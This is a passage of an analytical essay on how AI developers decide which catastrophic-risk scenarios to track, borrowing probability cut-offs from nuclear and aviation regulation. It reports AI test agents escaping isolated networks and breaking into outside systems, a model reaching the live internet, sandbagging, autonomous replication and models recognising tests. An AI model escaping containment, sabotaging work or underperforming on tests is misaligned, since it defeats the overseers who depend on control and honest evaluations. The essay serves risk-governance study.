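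The right-hand column adds the share that people with the full tree gave to the missing branches. The branches missing from the first shortened tree accounted for 39 percentage points, but "all other problems" rose by only 6.2, so people allowed for about a sixth of what was missing. With the second tree, they allowed for just over a quarter. Experienced mechanics also underestimated what was missing.

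Later researchers questioned how much of this was forgetting. Hirt and Castellan (1988) argued that people also interpret the remaining branches more broadly, for instance by counting an ignition fault as an engine fault, which would explain part of the shift. This would still be a problem for a risk team, because a danger filed under the wrong heading may get the wrong test.

Everyone in the experiment knew that cars have ignition systems. Frontier models have no complete fault tree to compare with, so the error could be larger, though an experiment about cars can't show by how much. The experiment suggests that experts' approval of a tidy risk map they have read is weak evidence that the map is complete. Reviewers would do better to write their own lists of risks before they see the developer's.

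### Ways to find what the list lacks

Barrett and colleagues, from outside Google DeepMind, found that the company's framework didn't cover severe accidental damage, even though the company already knew about this danger.

Developers can also use two independent lists to estimate roughly how many scenarios both have missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose the developer's team lists 30 scenarios and an outside team lists 24, of which 18 are the same. The estimated total is 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. Together the teams have found 36, so about four are missing. If only nine were the same, the estimated total would be 80 and the teams would have found 45, so about 35 would be missing.

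The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every scenario is equally easy to find. Real teams read the same papers and overlook the same strange possibilities, so the true number is probably higher. The method also counts scenarios without considering their severity, and one of the four could be the worst on the map. Even so, a developer can publish the estimate in answer to Collman and colleagues, and other people can challenge its assumptions.

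In open-ended testing, testers give a model ordinary or loosely defined work and see what goes wrong, so nobody has to name the harm in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip to the Philadelphia police came from a test like this, and a workshop probably wouldn't have proposed that scenario. But the police received the tip, so the test caused the problem it revealed. Open-ended testing also tends to miss rare harms. A failure that happens once in 10,000 sessions has only about a 26% chance of appearing in 3,000. Testers also have to recognise a harm when they see it. Someone looking for signs of hacking could easily overlook an assistant that was too reassuring about a lump.

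In structured hazard analysis, people go through a system's controls, which are easier to list than its disasters. In a method called STPA, analysts take each action that is supposed to keep the system safe and ask what happens if nobody takes it, if someone takes it when it does harm, if it comes too early or too late, and if it stops too soon or lasts too long. For the action "isolate the test network", the first question covers the open connections in Anthropic's tests, which everyone believed somebody had closed. The last covers OpenAI's agents, whose isolation ended partway through the run. Analysts can identify both failures without imagining hundreds of agents attacking a company.

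The evidence that STPA finds more than older methods is mixed. The *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018), who promote the method, reports that in comparisons STPA found everything the traditional analyses found and many more scenarios, often involving software. Sulaman and colleagues (2019) applied STPA and an older method to the same collision-avoidance system for cars and found almost all the same types of hazard with both. Neither comparison involved a general-purpose AI model.

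Meta uses similar reasoning for loss of control. Its researchers concluded that many paths to catastrophe involve the failure of the same few controls, so the company monitors those controls. It doesn't try to list every catastrophe an uncontrolled model could cause, since it considers many of them unforeseeable. A team that takes this approach can be prepared for a disaster even if it is wrong about the details, but it has to include every control that matters and monitor those it can't yet measure well, such as containment.

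## Numerical cut-offs for unlikely events and how far to trust them

The published tests for choosing which AI risks to track set no minimum probability, but some older fields have one. Nuclear waste storage engineers, nuclear power station analysts and the British officials who assess national emergencies can leave out an event if they show it is rare enough. A developer with too few specialists to study every scenario might want a similar cut-off, because a number is easier to check than the word "implausible", which can mean several things besides improbable.

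### The cut-offs in use

Nuclear waste can stay dangerous for many thousands of years, so engineers planning an underground store have to consider earthquakes, volcanoes and changes in climate over that time. US regulators limit this task with a numerical cut-off. At the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, which holds waste from nuclear weapons work, engineers need not consider events with less than one chance in 10,000 of occurring over 10,000 years, according to the regulation as reprinted on the website CustomsMobile.

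An earlier version of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Limits on performance assessments* used the same figure for Yucca Mountain, a proposed nuclear waste store in Nevada. The later version (2010) gives it as one chance in 100 million a year, which is 1/10,000 divided by 10,000 years. The rule had the same number in January 2025, according to FindLaw, and the Environmental Protection Agency's matching standard, reprinted by J. J. Keller (2025), also uses it.

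The Yucca Mountain rules extend the assessment to a million years after disposal. Over that period, an event exactly at the very low yearly limit has about a 1 in 100 chance of happening.

The two sites' rules also differ in whether they require exclusion. In New Mexico, engineers may ignore events below the limit, but at Yucca Mountain the Department of Energy must leave them out of its main calculations. For two narrower questions, the protection of groundwater and the effects of someone accidentally drilling into the store, the department must also leave out events with a chance below 1 in 100,000 a year. It may omit a more likely event if including it would not significantly change the results for the first 10,000 years.

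Nuclear power stations have a different cut-off for hazards from outside the plant. Older US plants could usually leave out a hazard if it would damage the reactor core less often than once in a million years, according to *Screening of Other External Hazards in Generation III+ and Generation IV Nuclear Power Plants* (Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues, 2026). US guidance tells analysts to lower this limit for safer plants. For the newest designs it is about once in 100 million years, or 1% of the risk from faults inside the plant.

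Fiely and colleagues, who work for Westinghouse, which sells such reactors, argue that the lower limit takes a lot of engineering time without making anyone safer. But the lower limit is justified because the old one could have let analysts ignore a hazard larger than the risk they were studying. Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor has an estimated 4 in 10 million chance a year of core damage from internal faults, and under the old limit analysts could have ignored an outside hazard with a chance of 9 in 10 million, more than twice as large.

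The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) standard *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants: Design* (2016) requires designers to "practically eliminate" accidents that could cause an early or a large release of radioactive material. Designers can claim to have done so if such an accident is physically impossible, or if they are highly confident that it is extremely unlikely. The definition sets no numerical cut-off. In a technical document from the same year, the IAEA adds that meeting a probability cut-off isn't enough by itself, and that designers should still make any reasonably practicable improvement.

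The British government sets its cut-off in the method for its National Security Risk Assessment, a confidential document that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence. A risk generally qualifies if there is evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that it will happen in the next year. An attack can also qualify without a probability estimate if there is credible evidence that someone has the intent and capability to carry it out and that the country is vulnerable to it.

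The document also gives the wrong percentage for the limit. One in 100,000 is 0.001%, but the document has 0.00001%, which is 1 in 10 million. An official using the percentage would keep a risk with a one in a million chance, while a colleague using the fraction would drop it.

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of this assessment. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the lowest likelihood band as "less than 0.2%", with no lower limit. For accidents and natural hazards, the 0.2% covers five years, which is about 1 in 2,500 a year. If the 1 in 100,000 limit still applies, a risk near the top of this band could be 40 times as likely as one near the bottom.

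### Ignoring an event and accepting a risk

All these numbers are cut-offs for whether an event has to be analysed. Regulators also set limits for whether an analysed risk is low enough to accept. The best known is US aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour for catastrophic failures. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes this limit and the British nuclear one in the table. The limits for releases of nuclear waste come from *Containment requirements* in the Code of Federal Regulations.

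| Field | Number | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear waste | 1 in 10,000 over 10,000 years | Whether to analyse an event |
| US nuclear waste | 1 in 10 over 10,000 years | Whether to accept the chance of a release above the permitted quantity |
| US nuclear waste | 1 in 1,000 over 10,000 years | Whether to accept the chance of a release ten times that size |
| US nuclear power, outside hazards | 1 in a million a year (older plants); about 1 in 100 million (newest) | Whether to analyse a hazard in detail |
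| UK nuclear power, death of a member of the public | Above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable; below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable | Whether to accept the risk from a plant |
| UK national risks | 1 in 100,000 in the next year | Whether to include a risk in the assessment |
| US aviation | 1 in a billion per flight hour | Whether to accept a catastrophic failure |

Aviation accepts a one in a billion risk, but engineers know a failure is that rare only after they have studied it. A developer therefore can't use that figure to justify leaving a scenario unstudied.

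The cut-off for ignoring an event also has to be much lower than the limit on total risk. Suppose ten separate events could each cause a very large release from a waste store, and each has a probability just under the cut-off of 1 in 10,000 over 10,000 years. Engineers could ignore all ten, yet the combined probability of such a release would be almost 1 in 1,000, the most that regulators accept.

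A developer should state its cut-off per year and across all copies of the model, because a failure that is rare in any one conversation or test run can still happen often. If an AI assistant handles a billion conversations a day, a failure that happens in one conversation in a billion will happen about once a day. The three break-ins that Anthropic found among its 141,006 test runs come to about 1 in 47,000 runs. A cut-off of 1 in 10,000 per run would have excluded this scenario, even though it had already happened.

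### How splitting a risk can hide it

Analysts can get almost any risk below a cut-off by dividing it into enough parts. Suppose a developer lists 1,000 independent scenarios, each with a one in a million chance of happening in a year. The chance that at least one happens is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1/1,000.

With the British limit of 1 in 100,000, the developer could drop all 1,000 scenarios, although their combined probability is 100 times the limit.

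A careful team can make this mistake without meaning to. The coding agent's entry has an estimate of 0.002 backdoors a year. Suppose the team, to be thorough, distinguishes six ways to hide instructions in a bug report, six kinds of backdoor and six parts of the software library, which gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 scenarios. If they are equally likely, each has a chance of about 0.0000093 a year, just under 1 in 100,000, so the added detail makes every scenario easier to dismiss.

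Fiely and colleagues' calculation for meteorites shows the same effect with real figures. They divide meteorites into 17 sizes and estimate how often each would hit close enough to devastate a nuclear plant. Sixteen of the sizes fall below the limit for the newest plants, which is 1 in 100 million a year, but together those 16 come to about 3.5 in 100 million. Fiely and colleagues added up all 17 sizes and concluded that they couldn't dismiss meteorites without more work.

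### Grouping and a limit on the total

One remedy is to group similar scenarios before applying the cut-off. US nuclear waste rules do this to some extent. An appendix to the general standard applies the limit of 1 in 10,000 to "categories of events or processes". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Review Plan for Safety Analysis Report* tells agency staff to check that the Department of Energy has not used "a narrow definition" to exclude a class of scenarios too early.

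For example, in the department's own studies, engineers had to consider whether the buried waste could start a nuclear chain reaction, which could happen in several ways. The *Screening Analysis for Criticality Features, Events, and Processes for License Application* (2004) excluded chain reactions only because the total probability of all the ways it analysed was below the limit.

A reasonable rule is to group scenarios that lead to the same harm and have to get past the same safeguards. The 216 backdoor scenarios belong in one entry because they all end with a backdoor in hospital software and all have to get past the same filter and reviewer. If a developer put every scenario into one group called "our model causes a disaster", the group would never fall below the cut-off, so the cut-off wouldn't help anyone decide which scenarios to exclude.

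Grouping scenarios can also hide important differences between them. Under the British method, officials supply generic scenarios that can represent a type of risk. For years, the country planned for pandemics mainly around an influenza scenario, and the Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, in July 2024, concluded that it had prepared for the wrong pandemic. A group needs a shared probability, but planners may still have to prepare for each scenario in it separately.

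The other remedy is to limit the total probability of everything left out. Suppose a developer will accept 0.01 severe accidents a year across its whole risk map, and allows excluded scenarios to make up 1% of that, or 0.0001 a year. It could then drop at most 100 scenarios that each have a one in a million chance of happening in a year. This limit holds whether or not the scenarios are independent, because the chance that at least one happens cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities.

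Aviation's limit of one in a billion comes from a similar calculation. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on its rule 25.1309, regulators began with a total of 1 in 10 million per flight hour for all catastrophic failures caused by an aircraft's systems. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 such possible failures, a number the guidance admits is arbitrary, and gave each an equal share of the total. If an aircraft had 1,000 possible failures, each could meet the limit while the total was ten times too high.

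A limit on the total probability covers only listed scenarios, and it is no more reliable than the estimates behind it. If the team has underestimated all 100 probabilities by a factor of ten, the total will also be ten times too low.

### The case for ignoring tiny probabilities

The practical case for a cut-off is that specialists' time is scarce and very small estimates are hard to tell apart. Few experts could explain why a new danger has a chance of one in a billion rather than one in a trillion. These are good reasons to study likely scenarios first, but they don't show that an unlikely scenario doesn't matter, particularly if checking it would take five minutes.

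Some philosophers defend a stronger claim, that a person should treat small enough probabilities as zero however much is at stake. Their best-known example is Pascal's mugging, from Nick Bostrom's 2009 paper of that name, which developed an idea of Eliezer Yudkowsky's. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon promises that if you give him your wallet, he will come back tomorrow with an enormous reward.

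Suppose the wallet holds £10 and you think there is one chance in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) that he is telling the truth. If he offers something worth £10¹⁸ to you, the offer has an expected value of 10¹⁸/10¹⁵ = £1,000, so you should apparently hand over the wallet. If you lower your estimate, he can promise more. The argument for a cut-off has four steps:

1. If people should always multiply value by probability, a large enough reward outweighs any small probability.
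2. A mugger can always name a larger reward.
3. People would therefore have to give their wallets to anyone with a sufficiently extravagant story, which is absurd.
4. So people should stop multiplying at some point and treat the probability as zero.

Bradley Monton reaches this conclusion in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He argues that people who always maximize expected utility can end up poor and close to death for the sake of rewards they will almost certainly never receive.

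The third step is convincing, but the fourth doesn't follow from it, because a person could refuse the mugger without using a cut-off. There may be a limit to how valuable any reward can be. Or the probability that the mugger will pay could fall faster than the promised reward grows, since a man who offers £10¹⁸ is much less believable than one who offers £20.

Philosophers who want a cut-off disagree widely about where to put it. In the eighteenth century the Comte de Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, a risk such men usually ignored. Monton suggests about 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is 200 billion times smaller. Even the yearly limit for Yucca Mountain is 20 million times larger than Monton's cut-off, so his argument can't justify the cut-offs that engineers use. It gives a developer even less reason to ignore a disaster with a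 1 in 100,000 chance.

### The case against

Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson, in *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020), argue that no such cut-off belongs in a theory of how people should make decisions. ("De minimis" is a legal term for matters too small to bother with.) Their argument is a dilemma:

1. A cut-off applies either to each risk separately or to risks added together.
2. If it applies separately, people may ignore risks that together make someone's death certain.
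3. If it applies to the total, people have to know all the small risks before they can ignore any of them, and nobody with limited time and information can do that.
4. So the cut-off either gives terrible advice or is unusable.

The second step applies the division problem to deaths. If a factory's smoke gives each of 10 million neighbours a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of dying, about ten people will die. But someone who ignores any risk to an individual neighbour below 1 in 100,000 would treat the smoke as harmless.

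The third step is less persuasive for a developer's risk map. A team can give each scenario a rough estimate in a few minutes, add the estimates up, and save detailed tests for the scenarios that matter most. The objection still applies to scenarios nobody has listed, because the total leaves them out.

Petra Kosonen's *Probability Discounting and Money Pumps* makes a different objection, that people who treat small probabilities as zero can be led into a series of choices that leaves them worse off whatever happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer ignores any probability below 1 in 100,000. It has a 1 in 10 chance of winning a contract with a hospital group. If it wins, it faces a 1 in 50,000 chance of a disaster unless it buys a £100,000 safeguard. It has already ordered the safeguard, and will pay for it only if it wins the contract.

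Today the chance of disaster without the safeguard is 1/10 × 1/50,000 = 1 in 500,000, so the developer counts it as zero. Cancelling the order costs £1,000 and saves £10,000 on average, so the developer cancels. If it then wins the contract, the chance rises to 1 in 50,000, which it can't ignore, and it pays £1,000 to place the order again.

| | Keeps the order | Cancels, and reorders if needed |
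|---|---|---|
| Loses the contract | Pays nothing | Pays £1,000 |
| Wins the contract | Pays £100,000 | Pays £102,000 |

In both cases, the developer would have done better to leave the order alone. It could avoid the loss by foreseeing that it would reorder, but then it would be planning around its own cut-off. Kosonen considers several such ways to avoid the problem and concludes that it still makes the cut-off much less plausible.

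These objections are strong against the claim that small probabilities don't matter. They are weaker against using a cut-off to decide what to study first, because a developer can still add a cheap safeguard against a scenario that falls below the cut-off.

### When the argument itself is wrong

Even a well-chosen cut-off depends on the estimate compared with it. *Probing the Improbable* (2010), by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, is partly about claims that particle collider experiments were safe. It points out that a very small estimate is usually the conclusion of an argument, and the argument may be wrong. The error could be in the scientific theory, in how the analysts modelled the particular case, or in the arithmetic.

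Let *X* be the harm and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. The probability of harm is then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose an argument concludes that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong, and if it is wrong, a 1 in 1,000 chance of the disaster. Then

P(*X*) = (1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/1,000,000.

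The true estimate is about 1,000 times the claimed one, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The table shows how this estimate changes with each number.

| Claimed chance of harm | Chance that the argument is wrong | Chance of harm if it is wrong | Overall chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
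| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 million |

Claiming an even lower probability makes no difference, as the second row shows. Checking the argument for mistakes would help much more. The last row shows why the formula doesn't make every small probability suspect. If someone miscalculates the odds of winning a lottery, the real odds are still tiny, so the possible mistake adds little. The formula matters most when the argument is the main reason for thinking that the harm is unlikely.

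The Castle Bravo nuclear test shows how such an argument can fail. On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tonnes of TNT. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, which makes the explosion more powerful, and assumed that lithium-7 would contribute almost nothing.

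But lithium-7 also produces tritium when very fast neutrons hit it. The explosion was equal to 15 million tonnes of TNT, two and a half times the prediction. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat with 23 people on board, one of whom died that year.

The designers' model left out the reaction that mattered, so more careful arithmetic would not have helped them. Under that model, an explosion of 15 million tonnes would have looked close to impossible. One famous failure can't show how often expert arguments are wrong, and physicists in the same weapons programme had correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere. But the failure makes it hard to believe that the chance of a serious mistake in a new field is ever much below 1 in 1,000.

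A second argument can reduce the risk from mistakes if it is independent of the first. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in a million, and the risk from mistakes falls from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion. In practice, two arguments often share an assumption. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the shared assumption is false, the risk from mistakes is about 1 in 10 million, 100 times higher than with full independence.

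### What carries over to frontier AI

Nuclear analysts can draw on a record of past events, but AI developers have no comparable record for frontier models. For Yucca Mountain, the NRC wanted the Department of Energy to document volcanic activity near the site over about 12 million years. If too few events had occurred there, the department was to use data from similar places with many more.

Engineers can estimate the reliability of a power grid from the known failure rates of its generators, lines and transformers. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates. A model may also fail in ways that nobody anticipated. They recommend that assessors estimate probability and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions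 behind each estimate.

Broad bands reflect uncertainty better than precise figures, but they make a cut-off harder to apply. Suppose the cut-off is 1 in 100,000 a year, and three specialists put the chance that the coding agent will switch off its own filter and cause serious harm at 1 in 10 million, 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. The median estimate is well below the cut-off, but the mean, about 1 in 30,000, is above it.

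Under the NRC's review plan for Yucca Mountain, staff use the mean of the range of estimates. This rule is sensible for AI too, because it gives weight to a specialist who may have noticed something the others missed. It also means that a team needs good grounds for rejecting the highest estimate before it can exclude the scenario.

Tests can't easily supply the missing frequencies. When Fiely and colleagues needed the frequency of a solar flare larger than any in 400 years of records, they used a standard formula that counts no events as half an event, which gave 0.5/400, or 1 in 800 a year. By the same formula, if the coding agent ignores all of 500 planted instructions, the estimate of how often it obeys is 0.5/500, or 1 in 1,000. With 10 attacks a year and a reviewer who misses 1 backdoor in 20, that makes

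10 × 1/1,000 × 1/20 = 1/2,000 a year,

The estimated probability is 50 times the cut-off. To get it down to 1 in 100,000, the developer would need 25,000 test attacks without a failure. At 500 a month, that would take more than four years, and the developer would have replaced the model several times by then. The developer could test faster, but would also have to show that real attackers behave like its testers.

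The possibility of a faulty argument limits the claim further. Suppose a team says that its test agents can't reach the internet. It thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that it is wrong about this, and a 1 in 50 chance of serious harm within a year if it is. The overall chance of serious harm is then at least 1 in 1,000, even if the team's report gives a smaller number. To get below a cut-off of 1 in 100,000 without other safeguards, the team would have to expect to be wrong less than once in 2,000 such claims, and few developers could say that after the open connections and escapes of 2026.

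Developers also have a reason to prefer low numbers. Koessler and colleagues warn that limits on acceptable risk may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. The temptation is probably stronger when a limit is used to exclude scenarios, because nobody tests an excluded scenario and evidence against the low estimate may never emerge. Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to determine decisions, and recommend using them mainly to help choose the capability levels at which stronger safeguards apply.

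A developer can still use a cut-off alone to keep scenarios on the map, but not to exclude them. If a rough estimate puts a group of scenarios above 1 in 100,000 a year, the group stays. To exclude a group that falls below the cut-off, the developer also needs a reason to trust the estimate, such as an inspected physical barrier or a long record of ordinary use. It should then add the group's probability to the total for excluded scenarios. Under a rule like this, a developer could rarely use a number to exclude a new kind of AI failure, but it could exclude a well-understood hazard, such as a meteorite hitting its data centre.

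The assessment period also has to be much shorter than in geology. The British government assesses attacks over two years rather than five because, according to its guide, malicious threats can change much more quickly. If the chance of a harm doubles every four months, a scenario with a 1 in 100,000 chance a year will reach 1 in 12,500 after twelve months. An estimate for a frontier model might therefore need to expire after a few months.

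The British alternative for attacks may be the most useful part of these rules for AI, because it doesn't require an estimate of frequency. In December 2025 nobody could have calculated the yearly chance that a foreign government would use a coding agent to break into a hospital. But there was good evidence that state-sponsored hackers had the intent and the capability, and hospitals were vulnerable, so the scenario would have qualified. A developer could apply a similar test to accidents by assessing the model instead of an attacker. If a model can cause a harm, has shown some propensity to do so in tests, and has the tools and access it would need, the scenario belongs on the map even if its probability can only be guessed.

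## Setting a scenario aside so that it can be brought back

Developers can rarely exclude a new kind of AI failure using a number alone, but they can't monitor every scenario. They have several options between excluding a scenario and monitoring it, which differ in how much work on it continues.

| Choice | What the developer keeps doing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full monitoring | Tests for the danger before each major release and prepares safeguards | OpenAI's tracked categories |
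| Research category | Studies the danger and tries to develop tests for it | OpenAI's research categories; Meta's "emerging" outcomes |
| Cheap indicator | Takes one simple measurement and looks closer if it passes a set level | Meta's suggested test with a simulated drone |
| Dated exclusion | Nothing until a set date or event | Anthropic's sabotage reports come closest |
| Dropping the scenario | Nothing | |

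OpenAI's five research categories are long-range autonomy, nuclear and radiological weapons, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in tests), autonomous replication (a model that copies itself, acquires resources and resists shutdown) and undermining safeguards. Some need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. Others wouldn't cause severe harm directly but could weaken the protection against risks that OpenAI does track.

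Each research category comes with a "potential response". If a model sandbags, for example, OpenAI would find a test method that overcomes the sandbagging or assume a cautiously high score. For autonomous replication, the response is to make it a tracked category. Planning a response in advance is useful, but OpenAI doesn't specify what measurement would prompt that change. It promises only to review each category "periodically" and pass the results to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. OpenAI could therefore leave a danger in a research category for years without breaking its promise.

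A test that is easy to run can often help rule out a risk but can't confirm it. OpenAI notes this limit in some tests of whether a model has reached a new level of risk. Meta's drone test has a similar limit, because a model that passes it may still be harmless.

### How Anthropic argues that some paths are unlikely

Anthropic's reports on sabotage contain the most detailed public arguments that particular scenarios are unlikely. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic still monitors its models for sabotage, so the scenarios stay on the map, but the arguments are useful examples of the reasoning that an exclusion would need.

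The first report, from 2025, covered nine paths to harm. According to METR (2025), the report concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible", and that this would also hold for future models within a stated scope. The conclusion no longer applies when a model falls outside that scope. METR agreed that the risk was low, although one disagreement slightly reduced its confidence.

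The February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 listed eight paths. According to the news site SOFX, they included poisoning training data, sabotage at other AI developers and manipulating government decisions. Much of Anthropic's confidence came from the model's similarity to earlier ones that many people had used without signs of harmful intent. This is reasonable evidence about a model much like its predecessors, but it gets weaker with each large improvement. It also depends on how thoroughly anyone has looked for such signs. An early version of the same model had broken into outside systems in January, and Anthropic didn't know. The break-in shows that a clean record can be wrong, though it wasn't necessarily sabotage.

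By August, Anthropic had organised its argument into eight numbered claims, mainly about Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model it calls Model 2. One claim is that severe misalignment is "very unlikely" to be both unknown and pervasive, meaning present across most situations. Four supporting claims draw on experience with earlier models, experience with training designed to produce bad behaviour, how Anthropic trained these models, and its alignment tests. Each of these claims supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

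Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. As an invented example, suppose the chance of such misalignment would be 20% without any of this evidence, and each of the four arguments divides the odds by three. The odds fall from 1/4 to 1/4 × 1/81, so the chance is about 1 in 325. If two of the arguments are worthless for the same reason, the chance is about 1 in 37.

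*Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic concedes models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. This would weaken both the argument from alignment tests and the argument from earlier models, the latter to the extent that it relies on similar tests.

The seventh claim is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that Anthropic has considered enough paths to harm. Developers usually leave this assumption unstated, but stating it gives reviewers a specific claim to dispute.

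In a February risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support that conclusion. The risk could still have been very low, but a developer shouldn't exclude a scenario based on an argument that doesn't support its conclusion. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Opus 4.6, was more favorable. It judged that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved the report in places.

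The August misalignment argument received a lighter review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

### What an exclusion record needs

Campos and colleagues advise developers to exclude a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and to justify and document the decision. Scientists agree on little about frontier AI, so a developer that followed this strict rule would exclude almost nothing new. With an exclusion record, a developer can set a scenario aside on weaker grounds, provided that the decision is temporary and reversible.

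Such a record needs eight items. Some come from existing practice, and others are proposals made here.

| Item | What to write | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The shortest chain of events that ends in the harm | Existing risk registers |
| Sense of "implausible" | Impossible under stated conditions, very improbable, no known path, not reasonably foreseeable, or nothing added by the model | Proposed here |
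| Evidence | Tests, inspections and searches, and who did them | Existing practice |
| Assumptions | Whatever must stay true for the exclusion to hold | Existing risk registers |
| Reopening observation | An event or measurement that ends the exclusion | Adapted from assumption-based planning and the EU Code |
| Expiry date | The day the exclusion ends unless someone renews it | Proposed here |
| Owner | A named person | Campos and colleagues |
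| Challenger | Someone outside the owner's team who can force a new assessment | Adapted from Campos and colleagues |

Recording the observation that would reopen a scenario requires the least new practice. Under the EU Code, a developer already records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold, and OpenAI says it does this. The proposal extends this to scenarios that a developer has decided not to assess.

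The owner should be a person, and the holder of a named post should take over the record if that person leaves. If a record belongs only to "the preparedness team", a reorganisation could leave nobody responsible for its expiry date. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Few companies have a senior person who could take over such records. Of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, only Anthropic's documented a position similar to an executive risk officer.

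The challenger needs access to the evidence and a duty to use it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so when *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) urged it to request one next time. The report includes a review by Claude, which may catch mistakes but isn't independent, because the report is about Claude models.

### A record for a test agent that acts on an outside system

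The following record is illustrative. No developer wrote it, and all its details are invented.

| Item | Entry, 2 February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scenario | During a hacking test, an agent reaches a computer outside the test network and copies or changes something on it. |
| Sense of "implausible" | Very improbable: 1 in 100,000 a year for serious harm, while the network is isolated |
| Evidence | The contractor's written statement that the network has no internet access; no known escape in 40,000 runs, most of which nobody has read |
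| Assumptions | (1) The network has no outside connection. (2) No agent can find an unknown flaw and get out. (3) An agent that sees signs that a system is real will stop. |
| Reopening observation | Any traffic from the test network to an outside address; any report, from any developer, of a test agent acting on a real system |
| Expiry date | 30 April 2026, or the first test of a more capable model if that is earlier |
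| Owner | Head of evaluations (named), then the successor in that post |
| Challenger | An outside evaluator with access to the full logs, who can reopen the record and must check it before any renewal |

Writing the evidence down makes it easy to see how thin it is. The estimate of 1 in 100,000 depends on a contractor's statement that nobody has checked. A sensible reviewer would probably have refused the exclusion, or at least asked for a test of the network first. If the exclusion had gone ahead, later events would have reopened it several times.

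| Date in 2026 | Event | Part of the record affected |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April | The record expires. | All of it; the owner needs new evidence to renew it |
| July | OpenAI traces the attack on Hugging Face to its own test agents, which escaped through an unknown flaw. | Second assumption |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three break-ins through connections left open by mistake. | First assumption |
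| 9 September | Anthropic describes a fourth break-in, from January, and finds that clearer signs of a real system barely changed what Mythos 5 did. | Evidence and third assumption |
| 20 September | An OpenAI model reaches the live internet during training. | Scenario, which covers only tests |

The record expires more than two months before any of the public incidents, but the expiry date would achieve little if the owner could renew the record just by signing it again. If renewal required someone to try to reach the internet from inside the test network, that person could have found an open connection in April.

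The January break-in happened before the record's date, so the evidence was already out of date when the invented team wrote it down. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found the relevant transcripts while gathering material to share with METR. This is a good reason to give a challenger the full logs, because preparing them can reveal a gap before the challenger starts work.

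OpenAI's actual decision resembled the second assumption. According to The Next Web, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company's monitoring didn't cover the model that escaped because the company had underestimated it. If OpenAI had written down an assumption that this model couldn't escape, staff could have retested that specific claim as models improved. OpenAI now tests such an assumption directly by having teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the live internet from inside its research systems.

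### When watching pays

Suppose a scenario has a yearly probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, and a warning would let someone prevent the harm with probability *q*. Watching for it is then worth *p* × *L* × *q* a year. With a probability of 1 in 100,000, a loss of $10 billion and a 50% chance that a warning prevents it, this comes to

1/100,000 × $10,000,000,000 × 0.5 = $50,000 a year.

If the probability is one in a million, watching is worth $5,000. The table assumes that an indicator costs $20,000 a year to run.

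| Yearly probability | Value of watching | Value after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $500,000 | $480,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| 1 in a million | $5,000 | −$15,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | $500 | −$19,500 |

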